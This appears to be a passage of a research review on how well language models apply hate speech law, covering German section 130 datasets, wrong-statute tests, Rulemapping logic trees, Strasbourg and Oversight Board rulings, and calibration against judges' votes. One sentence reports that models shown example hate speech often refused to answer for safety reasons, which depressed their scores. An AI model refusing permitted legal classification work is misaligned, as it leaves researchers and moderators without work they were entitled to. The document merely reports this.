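Only 80 of the 1,000 posts had featured in a court decision. Zufall and colleagues found these through court decisions, news reports and similar sources. Of the rest, 675 are tweets from an earlier research competition on offensive language, 157 were invented by volunteers, and 88 came from an anti-hate-speech initiative. The labels on the 80 court posts show whether each is punishable under the EU scheme, not what the court decided, so they cannot be used to test whether a model agrees with a court. Only about five of the 80 count as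 punishable under that scheme. Courts may still have convicted the people who wrote the others, either for a different offence, such as insult, or under a law protecting a group that the EU decision leaves out.

Later papers differ on who labelled the posts. Ludwig and colleagues write that three experts and two groups of laypeople labelled each one, while von Cossel writes that two paid laypeople labelled each one and a legal expert reviewed about a tenth. According to the original paper, Zufall and colleagues worked in two stages, which explains the difference.

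They first ran a trial with 156 of the invented posts. Public prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre judged these under section 130, relying on their training rather than the labelling steps. The posts had to be invented because prosecutors must open an investigation into any real post they consider punishable. Laypeople judged the same posts, some with the labelling steps and some with only the statute. In the second stage, two paid laypeople labelled all 1,000 posts under the EU scheme, and a fully qualified lawyer labelled 101 of them.

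Ludwig and colleagues compared models with prosecutors on 150 of the invented posts, while Von Cossel used the full dataset and compared models mainly with laypeople. This difference matters because the prosecutors agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.79) and the laypeople did not. On whether a post was punishable, the two laypeople who labelled the full dataset had a kappa of 0.33 with each other, and of 0.43 and 0.37 with the lawyer.

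### From the constitution down to case law

Ludwig and colleagues wanted to know what kind of legal knowledge helps a model most. A German lawyer assessing a post considers the constitution, then the statute, then the court decisions that define the statute's terms, and the prompts followed the same order. At the most abstract level, the researchers asked the model whether freedom of speech under Article 5(1) of the German constitution covered the post. In other prompts, they asked whether the post was criminally relevant under section 130(1), and gave the model either the section number alone, the full text, or a simplified version.

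More concrete prompts split the offence into stages. The model had to identify the group under attack and then decide whether the post incited hatred, called for violence, or insulted, slandered or disparaged that group. Ludwig and colleagues added definitions from case law, labelled examples, or both to these questions. They ran every prompt in six wordings and averaged the results. The models were Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2, all from 2024. The table shows the models' agreement with the prosecutors, with averages calculated from the published kappas.

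| Legal material in the prompt | Average kappa of the four models | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), number only | 0.14 | 0.41 (Command R+) |
| Article 5(1), full text | 0.09 | 0.24 (Phi-3) |
| Section 130(1), number only | 0.27 | 0.41 (Phi-3) |
| Section 130(1), full text | 0.17 | 0.32 (Command R+) |
| Section 130(1), simplified text | 0.19 | 0.38 (Phi-3) |
| Full text, with advice to consider group and conduct | 0.13 | 0.17 (Command R+) |
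| Separate questions on group and conduct | 0.10 | 0.21 (Command R+) |
| Separate questions with definitions | 0.24 | 0.29 (Command R+) |
| Examples only | 0.05 | 0.11 (Phi-3) |
| Separate questions with definitions and examples | 0.22 | 0.39 (Llama 3.1) |

The highest kappa, 0.41, is about half the prosecutors' 0.79. It is the best of 40 combinations of model and prompt, so some of it is probably luck. Both prompts that produced it gave the model a number but no legal text.

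The labelling steps helped people more than they helped the models. Laypeople who had only the statute reached a kappa of 0.31 with the prosecutors, and those who followed the steps reached 0.48. The models did worse on average with separate questions than with the statute alone. Some of the difference may come from the annotators' manual, which also explained the terms and gave examples. When Ludwig and colleagues added definitions to the separate questions, the models' average rose from 0.10 to 0.24. Asking a model "does this incite hatred?" helps little if it interprets the phrase in its everyday sense.

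Adding examples to the definitions was less reliable. It raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.16 to 0.39 but lowered Phi-3's from 0.28 to 0.05. Ludwig and colleagues observed that models shown additional hate speech often refused to answer for safety reasons, so part of the drop reflects safety training rather than how well the models understood the examples.

### Asking about the wrong law

If models do as well with the section number alone as with anything else, they may not be using the law at all. Ludwig and colleagues tested this by asking Command R+ and Qwen 2 whether the posts were criminally relevant under unrelated sections, such as 123 (trespass) and 324 (water pollution), and under sections 400 and 1000, which do not exist. The correct answer is always no, and a model that always answered no would have a kappa of 0 with the prosecutors' labels for section 130.

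Command R+ scored between 0.40 and 0.52 with the six wrong section numbers, higher each time than its 0.32 with the correct one, section 130. Qwen 2 scored between 0.28 and 0.37 with the wrong numbers, compared with 0.29 for section 130. The models seem to have judged whether a post was bad enough to be a crime and ignored which crime the question was about. Their agreement with the prosecutors was not evidence that they could apply section 130.

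Command R+'s score fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 when the prompt contained the text of an irrelevant section, evidently because the model identified that the provision did not cover the post. With the text of section 130 it scored 0.32, the same as with the section number, but this score is better evidence of legal reasoning because the wrong text no longer produced similar agreement. Qwen 2 still scored between 0.16 and 0.34 with irrelevant texts, so the provision's text affected its answers much less.

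This check takes little effort, and researchers could use it in other tests. In the Oversight Board pilot, for instance, they could replace Meta's hate speech policy with an unrelated one and see whether GPT-4's decisions still matched the Board's.

Ludwig and colleagues also looked for contradictions between a model's answers on free speech and its answers on section 130. They counted a pair of answers as contradictory if the model classified a post as both protected speech and punishable, or as neither. Given only the article and section numbers, Command R+ gave contradictory answers on 60 per cent of posts, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. With the texts of the provisions, this fell to 34 per cent. Qwen 2 gave contradictory answers on 27 per cent of posts with the numbers and 38 per cent with the texts.

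These rates probably overstate the problem, because a post can fall outside both categories without contradiction. For example, it may be a criminal insult to one person but not attack a group. Ludwig and colleagues do not separate such cases from posts that a model called both protected and punishable, where the error is much clearer.

On the separate questions, Command R+ and Qwen 2 recognised calls for violence fairly well, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.68 when the prompt included definitions. For incitement to hatred, neither model scored above 0.05 with any prompt. They were also close to chance on insult and slander. They were better at naming the group under attack, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.51 when they could extract the name from the post instead of choosing from fixed categories.

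Calls for violence often contain words such as "burn" or "shoot", while incitement to hatred depends on whether a hostile remark goes beyond contempt and on what the speaker intended. People also find incitement to hatred hard to identify. In the full dataset, agreement between the two laypeople had a kappa of 0.56 on incitement to violence but only 0.11 on incitement to hatred, where one of them had a kappa of 0.00 with the lawyer. After a legal expert settled the disagreements, only 14 posts counted as inciting hatred, compared with 120 as inciting violence. A model's poor score on incitement to hatred may therefore partly reflect unreliable labels and too few examples.

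### Combining the answers with a logic tree

Separate questions did not help much in that study, even though the stages had a fixed rule for deciding whether a post was punishable. Von Cossel tested a more elaborate version of the idea, using a method named Rulemapping. A lawyer draws the offence as a tree whose end points, or leaves, are single questions. The model answers each one with yes or no, using a short summary of the relevant case law and commentary, and a program combines the answers. For the part of section 130(1) that covers inciting hatred and calling for violence, a simplified tree looks like this:

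offence = attack AND suited to disturbing the public peace AND protected target

attack = incitement to hatred OR call for violent or arbitrary measures

protected target = protected group OR section of the population OR individual member

Von Cossel illustrates the tree with a post that describes ethnic Germans as a "degenerate subhuman race of German potatoes" who should be wiped out and replaced. The post calls for violence, so it meets the attack element whether or not it also incites hatred. Germans are a protected target both as a national group and as a section of the population, making up roughly 90 per cent of the country's residents.

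Von Cossel concludes that the post is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because a majority does not face the systemic vulnerability and realistic threat of exclusion that this element requires. The other two elements are met, but the offence requires all three, so the post is not criminal, however hateful it is. A model that judged the post as a whole might well have called it criminal.

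The dataset's labels, however, leave out the public peace, and its steps make a call for violence against a national group punishable. If the annotators followed those steps, the test would count the tree's answer as an error, even though that answer follows from von Cossel's reading of the statute.

Von Cossel compared the tree with two ordinary prompts. The longer one contained the statute, definitions of its elements, an explanation of how they combine, and an instruction to work through them in order. The shorter one gave only the number and name of the offence. The main test used the 868 posts on which the two laypeople had agreed. Each cell below gives precision (lowered by false alarms), then recall (lowered by misses).

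| Model | Logic tree | Full law in one prompt | Number and name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

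For the first three models, the tree had a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89, while the two prompts had a precision of 0.34 to 0.49. The improvement came from putting the questions separately and not letting the model override the result. The legal material alone did not cause it, since the longer prompt covered the same elements and definitions as the tree but, for most models, was hardly more precise than the bare section number.

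Von Cossel's explanation is that models tend to confuse what is offensive with what is illegal. With ordinary prompts, most models flagged posts that denied the Holocaust, and sometimes posts that only mentioned it. The models were asked only about subsection (1) of section 130, and a different subsection bans Holocaust denial. The tree prevents this mistake because none of its questions concerns Holocaust denial as such.

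There is also a simpler, arithmetical reason. Any set of strict, separate conditions will tend to reduce false alarms and increase misses. Suppose that a model wrongly finds each of three required elements in 40 per cent of lawful posts. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly find all three in only about 6 per cent of those posts. Under the same assumption, a model that correctly finds each element in 90 per cent of punishable posts will find all three in only 73 per cent.

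This may have happened with GPT-5 mini, which found only about one in seven of the punishable posts. Von Cossel also developed the tree with GPT-4o, using around 50 other posts, so its questions may suit some models better than others. In 2022, Zufall and colleagues found a different trade-off with small classifiers that they trained on the dataset. Splitting the task into parts and combining the results raised recall from 0.28 to 0.43 but lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.41.

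The published figures imply that close to 80 of the 868 posts counted as punishable, so a baseline that always answers "not punishable" would be about 91 per cent accurate. Neither ordinary prompt reached that level with any model. The tree reached 97 or 98 per cent with the three best models, but only 90 per cent with DeepSeek V3 and 92 per cent with GPT-5 mini.

The figure of 80 is puzzling because Zufall and colleagues counted only 40 punishable posts in the entire dataset after a legal expert had settled the disagreements. Von Cossel probably derived the label from the annotations differently, and the tree's precision might change under the original count.

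The lawyer's labels are a stricter test but a very small one, since only nine of the 102 posts were labelled punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five other posts, for a precision of 0.62. Mistral Large also found eight but wrongly flagged seven. Both did better than with the ordinary prompts, but their precision was well below what they achieved on the laypeople's labels. GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, which was not one of the nine. With so few cases, GPT-4o's true precision could be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths. *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) now provides a larger set of expert labels, for which public prosecutors classified 351 comments under several German offences.

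Von Cossel is affiliated with both the Rulemapping Group in Berlin and a Max Planck Institute, and ran the experiments on a proprietary commercial version of the method. German courts, law firms and agencies have used Rulemapping for more than two decades. Von Cossel has published every model's classifications, so others can check the scores, but a test by researchers without a stake in the method would be more convincing. A legal researcher who did not specialise in section 130 built the tree in about three hours and refined it in another four or five.

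### When more law helps

A test on other German offences supports giving models more detailed law. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) classified tweets under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, which cover insult and defamation. They did this for GermEval 2026, a competition in which teams work on the same data. About 13 per cent of their 3,263 labelled tweets were criminally relevant. Their prompts ranged from the section titles alone to six separate questions about the elements of the offences.

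The average F1 score of four open-weight models (the mean for both outcomes) rose from 0.53 with the titles to 0.59 with the separate questions. GPT-5.5 improved much more, from 0.44 to 0.72. Its first score was below the 0.47 a model would get by always answering "not criminal". But its second prompt also contained labelled examples similar to the tweet in question, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the law. Examples alone raised the open-weight models' average from 0.50 to 0.57.

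Gnadt and colleagues note that their result contradicts that of Ludwig and colleagues. Newer models and a different offence may partly explain this. Another likely reason is how each dataset was labelled. Annotators of the defamation data had followed the same six steps as the separate questions, so the prompt described their procedure as well as the law. Von Cossel's reference labels also came from combining annotations of single elements. The prosecutors in the study by Ludwig and colleagues had judged each post as a whole, and there the separate questions helped only once the prompts defined their terms.

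More legal detail did not make the defamation results reliable. Even at their best settings, the open-weight models missed between 26 and 57 per cent of the criminally relevant tweets. A simple program that copied the label of the most similar known tweet scored 0.64, and only one of the four models consistently beat it. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using the models to sort posts for human review, not to decide cases.

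Keeping the posts the same and changing the law is a good way to test whether a model follows the law it is given. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides data for this test. Three people with training in law or criminology judged 100 hateful English tweets about women and immigrants under Greek, Italian and British law. The Italian hate speech law does not cover gender, so it did not apply to many tweets attacking women that might be punishable in Greece or the United Kingdom. A model that applies the statute in its prompt should change its answers accordingly.

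The experts often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law, but only 0.19 for Greek law. One tweet demanded that the United States "deport them all" and build a wall. Two experts saw no clear racial motive in its wording, while the third considered the political climate and the Mexican border and judged it prosecutable. Korre and colleagues preserved these disagreements by rating each tweet on a four-point scale based on how many experts would prosecute.

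Korre and colleagues then asked two models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 70B, to place the tweets on this scale. Without examples, adding the statute reduced the average error in three of six comparisons and increased it in the other three. Llama 3 improved under British law but got worse under Greek and Italian law. The average error was more than one point in all six comparisons, with or without the statute, whereas always answering "not prosecutable" would have produced an error of about 0.7 or 0.8. The models did better with examples, and Qwen2 beat this baseline for Italian law when it had both the statute and twelve examples. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the statute they were given.

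Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) had already found a gap between models' labels and their legal reasons in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*. They gave models eleven definitions from Canadian criminal law, provincial and territorial human rights codes and the policies of social media platforms. Law students supplied the reference labels by majority vote. GPT-4 did best, but its explanations contained serious legal errors. For example, it cited the Canadian offence of advocating genocide for a post that described women as objects one could buy. Asking models to explain their answers also made most of them less accurate. Every prompt included the definitions, so the study cannot show how much they helped.

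### Balancing with yes-or-no answers

Some legal questions are hard to split into separate elements. Von Cossel notes that deciding whether a post attacks a group under section 130 can require weighing human dignity and the public peace against the speaker's freedom of expression. In the tree, the model does this weighing in a single yes-or-no answer. The program doesn't record how close the decision was or which consideration prevailed, so it treats a borderline yes like an obvious one.

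Answering each question separately also makes it hard for one consideration to compensate for another. A judge might accept harsher language in a political debate than in an unprovoked attack, or give more weight to ambiguous words at a tense moment. A decision tree can reflect such interactions only if its designer anticipates them and adds a question for each. Von Cossel suggests replacing some yes-or-no answers with probabilities, or letting the model argue from similar cases.

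The defamation scheme in GermEval is a fixed procedure that does not weigh competing interests, so a default determines the answer when they conflict. Under the scheme, an insult that breaks a taboo and serves only to defame is punishable. For other disparaging opinions, a contribution to a matter of public interest counts against punishment, while criticism that mainly aims to offend counts in favour of it. If a tweet does both, the scheme leaves the decision to a judge. The competition allowed only yes or no, so Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided tweets as not punishable, giving the accused the benefit of the doubt. They acknowledge that the opposite choice would make sense for a tool that flags posts for review.

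Songailaitė, Pasvenskienė and Astromskis (2026), in *The Application of Large Language Models in Enforcing Prohibitions against Hate Speech*, simulated a court for Lithuanian hate speech cases in which separate model agents play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge. They report that, under carefully designed constraints, the models could reliably distinguish criminal hate speech from lawful expression. They still reject using the output as evidence on its own, because models invent material and nobody can fully inspect how models reach an answer. Unlike a single yes-or-no question, a simulated hearing puts the arguments for both sides before the judge agent. Testing whether that agent weighs them as a Lithuanian judge would requires cases that a Lithuanian court has decided.

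## What a ruling establishes when judges and standards disagree

The people who labelled posts for the national-law tests often disagreed. A ruling seems a firmer reference answer because a court or oversight body has heard the arguments and settled the dispute. But the ruling settles only the question put to that body, and the members may have disagreed about the answer or the standard behind it. A test that reduces the ruling to one word leaves out both the scope of the question and any disagreement among the members.

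### What "violation" and "no violation" can mean

A speaker may lose before the European Court of Human Rights only because the state stayed within its margin of appreciation. The Court may also rule in favour of a speaker whose statements it condemns. *Conflicting Conceptions of Hate Speech in the ECtHR's Case Law* (Sottiaux, 2022) discusses several such wins. In *Stomakhin v Russia* (2018), the Court accepted that some of the applicant's statements incited violence against the security forces, but it still found a violation because five years in prison and a ban on practising journalism were disproportionate.

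*Tagiyev and Huseynov v Azerbaijan* (2019) concerned an article comparing Islam unfavourably with Christianity. The Court thought some religious readers could see parts of it as an abusive attack capable of causing religious hatred. It found a violation largely because the national courts had not examined whether the author intended to incite anyone. As in *Sokolovskiy v Russia*, the Court might have ruled differently on the same words if the national courts had reasoned better.

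A model that answered "no violation" in *Stomakhin* because the statements incited violence would have been marked wrong, even though its reading of the speech was partly right. A model that answered "violation" because it wrongly classified all the statements as harmless criticism would have received full credit.

The labels change meaning again when a target of the speech brings the case. In *Aksu v Turkey* (2012), a man of Roma origin objected to an academic book about Roma in Turkey and to dictionary entries that repeated stereotypes. After the Turkish courts dismissed his claims, the Strasbourg Court found no racist intent in the works and no violation of his right to respect for private life, because Turkey had stayed within its margin of appreciation in protecting the publications. "No violation" here meant that a state could decline to act against a book, whereas in *Leroy v France*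 it meant that a state could punish a cartoonist.

| Who complained | "Violation" | "No violation" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The state restricted the speech without a proper legal basis, without good enough reasons or too severely | The state was entitled to restrict the speech as it did |
| The target | The state gave too little protection against the speech | The state was entitled to do no more than it did |

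Where a state may either restrict speech or permit it, a speaker who complained about a moderate penalty would lose, and so would a target of the speech who complained that there was no penalty. Both rulings would be "no violation", and neither would establish that the speech was incitement.

### The Bulgarian cases

In two judgments of 16 February 2021, the European Court of Human Rights found violations because Bulgaria had done too little to protect the targets of statements by Volen Siderov, a former journalist who led the far-right party Ataka. According to *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021), he called the Holocaust a lucrative lie in his books and accused a Jewish elite of seeking to enslave other peoples. *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria* (2021) quotes television programmes, many on the theme of "Gypsy terror", in which he accused Roma of genocide against Bulgarians.

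Two Jewish and two Roma applicants had sued him under Bulgaria's anti-discrimination law, seeking a public apology and an order that he stop. In the Jewish applicants' case, the Sofia City Court held that he had expressed beliefs on matters he considered socially important and had targeted nobody in particular, and that there was no proof he had caused anyone to treat the applicants worse. It therefore gave priority to his freedom of expression.

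The Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed with the Bulgarian courts in both cases. To decide whether the statements were serious enough to affect the private lives of people Siderov had not named, they considered how vulnerable the group was, the content, form and reach of his statements, and the position he held. They found extreme negative stereotyping meant to stir up hatred. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the Roma case, the Bulgarian courts had failed to strike a fair balance between the competing interests.

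If Bulgaria had instead given Siderov a modest fine and he had complained under Article 10, the Court would probably have rejected his complaint. The reference answer would then be "no violation" or "inadmissible" instead of "violation", although the Court's opinion of his statements would be the same. If a model has learned to associate the label "violation" with speech that deserves protection, that association would cause it to get the real cases wrong.

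A ruling also depends on the remedy at issue. In *Behar and Budinova v. Bulgaria*, Ilieva (2021) compares these judgments with *Panayotova and Others v Bulgaria* (2019), about a brochure from Siderov's party. The Court found the brochure virulently anti-Roma but rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It held that the state did not have to provide a criminal remedy because the brochure had not affected the applicants specifically enough. Two years later, the Court required Bulgaria to provide a civil remedy against similar material.

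Ilieva, a lawyer who brought the 2021 cases and represented the applicants until 2018, sees a bias against victims. The Court readily accepts that an attack on a whole community harms its members when a state has punished the speaker, but it makes the members show that the speech was severe enough when they complain themselves. It also weighed Siderov's freedom of expression against the applicants' rights, although it often refuses Holocaust deniers any protection under Article 10 when they bring the complaint.

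Part of this difference arises because the two kinds of case raise different legal questions. A state may be allowed to punish speech without being obliged to, so a target has more to prove than a government defending a penalty. That does not explain why Siderov's Holocaust denial should count as protected expression, even provisionally, in one kind of case but not the other. Ilieva counts only seven decided cases brought by the targets of general hate speech, compared with dozens brought by speakers. A random sample of Strasbourg judgments will therefore mostly test whether a model can tell when a state has restricted speech too much.

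Researchers could record, alongside the official outcome, who complained, about what measure, on which point the state won or lost, and how the Court described the speech. *Stomakhin* would then be recorded as a speaker's complaint that succeeded because of the penalty, with some of the speech classified as incitement. A model could receive credit for each part it got right.

### One test for hate speech or two

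Sottiaux argues that the Court uses different standards for similar speech. If he is right, more detailed labels would not help. Under what he calls the "bad tendency" test, a state may punish speech that insults, ridicules or slanders a group because it might encourage hatred later. The incitement test requires more than offensive content and a harmful tendency. The Court also examines the speaker's intention and the probable effects in context, and sometimes requires the danger to be imminent.

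Sottiaux traces the bad tendency test to *Féret v Belgium* (2009) and *Le Pen v France* (2010), about politicians who campaigned against immigration and Islam. The incitement test comes from Turkish cases of the late 1990s about statements on the Kurdish conflict. His main example of the conflict between the two tests is a pair of cases with similar circumstances and opposite results.

| | *Lilliendahl v Iceland* (2020) | *Savva Terentyev v Russia* (2018) |
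|---|---|---|
| Speech | An online comment calling homosexuality a disgusting deviation | A blog post imagining the daily burning of police officers in public ovens |
| Speaker and reach | An unknown member of the public, unlikely to attract much attention | The same |
| Penalty | A fine | A suspended prison sentence |
| The Court's view | Hate speech, which the state could punish | A provocative metaphor, which the state could not punish |

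The Russian post was far more violent in tone than the Icelandic one. The Court asked whether it was likely to provoke imminent unlawful action against the police, and found that it was not. In the Icelandic case, the hurtful and prejudicial content was enough.

A more favourable reading of the case law is that the Court applies one flexible test and weighs its parts differently depending on the circumstances, as it said in *Perinçek v Switzerland*. The two results need not conflict, because police officers exercise state power and must tolerate more abuse than a sexual minority with a history of persecution. *Kilin v Russia* (2021) also seems to fit this reading. The Court found no sign that racist material shared online would cause imminent violence, but treated the speaker's clear intention to promote hatred as outweighing that.

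Sottiaux accepts that the difference between police and a minority matters, but he doubts that it can explain the Icelandic result, since the comment posed hardly any real danger. His argument is strongest where the Court left a factor out. In *Féret* and *Le Pen* it did not consider how likely the harm was, and in *Le Pen* it did not discuss intention. The favourable reading can explain many of the differences in outcome, but it has trouble with these omissions, because a court that never examined a factor has not found that others outweigh it.

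Sottiaux suggests two possible reasons for the two standards, without claiming to prove either. Judges may disagree with one another, or the Court may be stricter with illiberal governments, which often use hate speech laws against their critics. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, because in his own examples the Court also applied the bad tendency test in favour of Turkey and Russia. He proposes abandoning that test, using the incitement test consistently, and adding a separate category for intentional intimidation of identifiable victims.

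The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hate Speech and the European Court of Human Rights* criticises the Article 17 cases on related grounds, arguing that the Court relies on vague values such as tolerance and social peace without defining them or examining evidence of harm. The post favours legal bans only where speech creates a demonstrable risk of violence, a narrower view than Sottiaux's.

A model that required a likely and imminent danger would get *Savva Terentyev* right and *Lilliendahl* wrong. One that treated degrading language about any group as sufficient would do the reverse. Both would be following reasoning found in the Court's judgments, and their accuracy would depend partly on how many cases of each type the researcher had chosen. A researcher could check whether a wrong answer reflects this conflict by giving the model the case twice, once with each test in the prompt. If the model reached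 the Court's result with the appropriate test, its original error came from the standard it applied rather than from misunderstanding the facts.

Raina and colleagues note that a prediction that differs from the Court's ruling may come from genuine ambiguity or subjectivity, and for this reason they put the quality of the legal reasoning above accuracy. But their students rated that reasoning against the Court's own assessment, so a sound argument based on the other line of cases could still have received a low rating.

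### Two posts about immigration

The Oversight Board discloses when its members disagree. Its decision in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) concerned two Facebook posts from before the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Meta had left both posts up, but a majority of the Board ordered their removal. A minority would have kept both.

The German post showed an apparently AI-generated image of a blonde woman raising her hand in a stop gesture. The text told people to stop coming to Germany because, thanks to the Green Party's immigration policy, the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Smaller text gave the address of an article on the German Parliament's website titled "Non-German suspects in gang rapes".

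Meta's policy forbids calling immigrants sexual predators, but only if the post refers to more than half of them. In confidential guidance, Meta tells moderators to leave a post up when this is unclear, and it thought this post was unclear. The majority thought the post plainly referred to immigrants in general, since it contained no qualifier such as "some". The minority found that it neither stated nor implied that all or most immigrants were rapists.

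The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the web address. The minority pointed out that the article discusses why immigrants may be over-represented in the crime statistics, which suggested to them that the post was not attacking most immigrants. The majority replied that readers saw only the title, which implied that gang rape suspects are generally foreign. A model given only the text of the post could assess the majority's argument but would not have the article the minority relied on.

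The majority also asked Meta to reverse its guidance, so that a user would have to make clear that a post referred to less than half of a group. A model that received the existing guidance and found the sentence ambiguous would have applied it correctly by answering "leave up", but the reference answer is "remove".

The Polish post came from the official page of Confederation, a far-right political alliance. It showed a Black man walking up behind the prime minister and referred to him by a word that the majority considered a racial slur, citing dictionaries, guidance from the Polish Language Council and the views of Black-led organisations. The minority accepted that the word might be offensive but wanted clearer evidence that it inherently created an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, as Meta's definition of a slur requires. The majority would have allowed the post without the word.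 Because the disagreement was about whether one word met a definition, a model's answers could reflect the majority's general view of racism and still match the minority's conclusion.

The members also disagreed about human rights standards. As in the Knin case, the majority did not require imminent harm and thought that labels or warning screens would not be enough. They argued that a platform that waited until violence was imminent would act too late. They believed that when many people repeat the claim that immigrants are rapists, it spreads fear and makes discrimination and violence more likely. They cited rising crime against migrants in Germany and experts who thought that online rhetoric might have contributed to attacks.

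The minority objected that this idea of cumulative harm is too elastic to meet basic requirements of causation. It argued that the posts called only for voting and public debate, and that voters have an interest in seeing what parties say. Both sides relied on the Rabat Plan of Action, but the majority used its six factors as a guide to risk, while the minority would allow removal only if imminent harm was likely.

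The majority's evidence concerns anti-immigrant rhetoric as a whole and does not show what a post with about 9,000 views added to it. That is a serious gap if each removal needs its own causal justification, but not if a platform may act against a pattern of posts. This is a disagreement about principle, and the outcome "remove" reflects the view that more members held.

### When the rules change

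On 7 January 2025, Meta revised its hate speech policy and renamed it the Hateful Conduct policy. The policy protects immigrants only against the most severe attacks, which it lists in its first tier. That tier used to cover accusations of less serious crimes as well as violent and sexual ones. Meta moved accusations of less serious crimes to the second tier, which does not protect immigrants.

A post claiming that most migrants are thieves therefore broke the rules in December 2024 and was allowed a few weeks later. Meta applies new policies to everything on the platform, including older posts, so the same post became permissible without being reposted. A post claiming that most migrants are rapists remained forbidden. The Board considered the German and Polish posts under both versions of the policy and reached the same result under each.

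Researchers could use this change to check whether a model follows the policy in its prompt. If they showed it the claim about thieves and the claim about rapists under each version of the policy, only its answer about thieves should change.

The published rules may still be incomplete. In April 2025, the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos of transgender people, one confronted in a university bathroom and the other winning a girls' race. Kayyali (2025), in *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, reports that the members agreed the new policy allowed both videos but disagreed about the old one. The ruling also revealed that, before January 2025, Meta's internal guidance made unpublished exceptions for calls to exclude people from sports and bathrooms based on gender. A model given only the public text of the old policy could have applied it faithfully and still reached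 a different answer from a moderator who had the guidance.

The majority found no likely or imminent risk of incitement to violence. Kayyali, who worked for the Board until June 2024, argues that the majority ignored evidence linking the account that posted the videos to threats against schools and hospitals, and accuses the Board of yielding to political pressure. Kayyali cites press reports that Meta executives told the Board the cases were politically sensitive, though not how to rule. Such contact could raise suspicion, but it does not establish why the members voted as they did.

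Kayyali also objects that the Board did not name the account. A model given only the Board's description would lack a fact that Kayyali thinks should have decided the case. The speaker's identity is one of the Rabat factors, but a researcher who added it would be giving the model more information than the published ruling appears to rely on.

The majority did not require imminent harm in the immigration decision, but in this one its absence counted in favour of leaving the videos up. The rulings can be partly reconciled, because the majority found that the immigration posts broke Meta's current rules and the videos did not. Even so, a model that learned from one ruling how much weight to give imminent harm might misjudge the other.

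### Scoring a model against the judges' votes

When a court publishes its judges' votes, researchers can compare them with a model's stated confidence. Suppose seven judges find a violation by four votes to three, a share of 57 per cent. One model gives "violation" a probability of 95 per cent, and another gives it 60 per cent. Both predict the outcome correctly, so they are equally accurate. A score that takes confidence into account would rank the first model higher if the target is the outcome, but the second higher if the target is the vote share.

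| Target for "violation" | Distance of the 95% model | Distance of the 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, counted as 100% | 5 points | 40 points |
| The vote share, 57% | 38 points | 3 points |

The first model scores better on the outcome because it was more confident in the right answer, but the second scores much better on the vote share. Both scores are valid and serve different purposes. A lawyer advising a client on whether a complaint will succeed needs the probability of the outcome. The vote share is more useful for testing whether a model can identify cases where reasonable judges could disagree.

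*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of a model's probability, which can express how likely the model's answer is to be correct or what share of people would choose that answer. The first can be higher or lower than the second. An observer who knows the judges' views well might be almost certain that the Court will find a violation by four votes to three. Another might have no idea how the Court will answer a new legal question and give each side 50 per cent, and then all seven judges agree.

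A vote share is also not the probability that the majority is legally correct. Judges hear the same arguments and deliberate together, so their seven votes are not independent evidence of the right answer. A four-to-three ruling binds the state as fully as a unanimous one. Seven votes would also give a poor estimate of opinion across the Court. If the judges were a random sample from a large bench, a four-to-three split would be compatible with anything from about 18 to 90 per cent of that bench supporting the majority.

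Confusing the two meanings can make a good model look bad. A model is calibrated if about 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence are correct. If a court decided 100 cases by four votes to three, and a model predicted the 57 per cent share exactly in each, its preferred answer would match the majority every time. Its accuracy would be 100 per cent and its confidence 57 per cent, so a standard calibration measure would report an error of 43 points even though the model had predicted the votes perfectly.

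In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with sentence pairs, each classified by 100 people. They built an artificial classifier that output the exact distribution of the answers, yet its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model that chose the majority answer only 74 per cent of the time. They recommend comparing the model's probabilities directly with the distribution of human answers for each item. With two possible answers, their strictest measure is the distance in the second row of the table above.

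### Split votes in European Court data

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) collects the judges' votes for about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. A case can involve several articles, and only about 7 per cent of the 17,604 combinations of case and article had a split vote. In seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented in around 60 per cent of the split votes, so close votes like the four-to-three example are rare.

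This makes an average over all cases misleading. A model that predicted every outcome correctly with complete confidence, even when judges disagreed, would differ from the vote shares by only about two percentage points on average. Researchers have to report the split cases separately to learn anything about disagreement.

Xu and colleagues did this for a classifier based on LEGAL-BERT, the small language model for legal text described earlier. The classifier performed worse on split decisions, with an F1 score of 0.54, compared with 0.69 on unanimous ones. But among the split decisions, the classifier's difficulty with a case was almost unrelated to how deeply the judges had divided. Its probabilities differed from the vote shares by an average of 25 percentage points on unanimous decisions and 41 on split ones.

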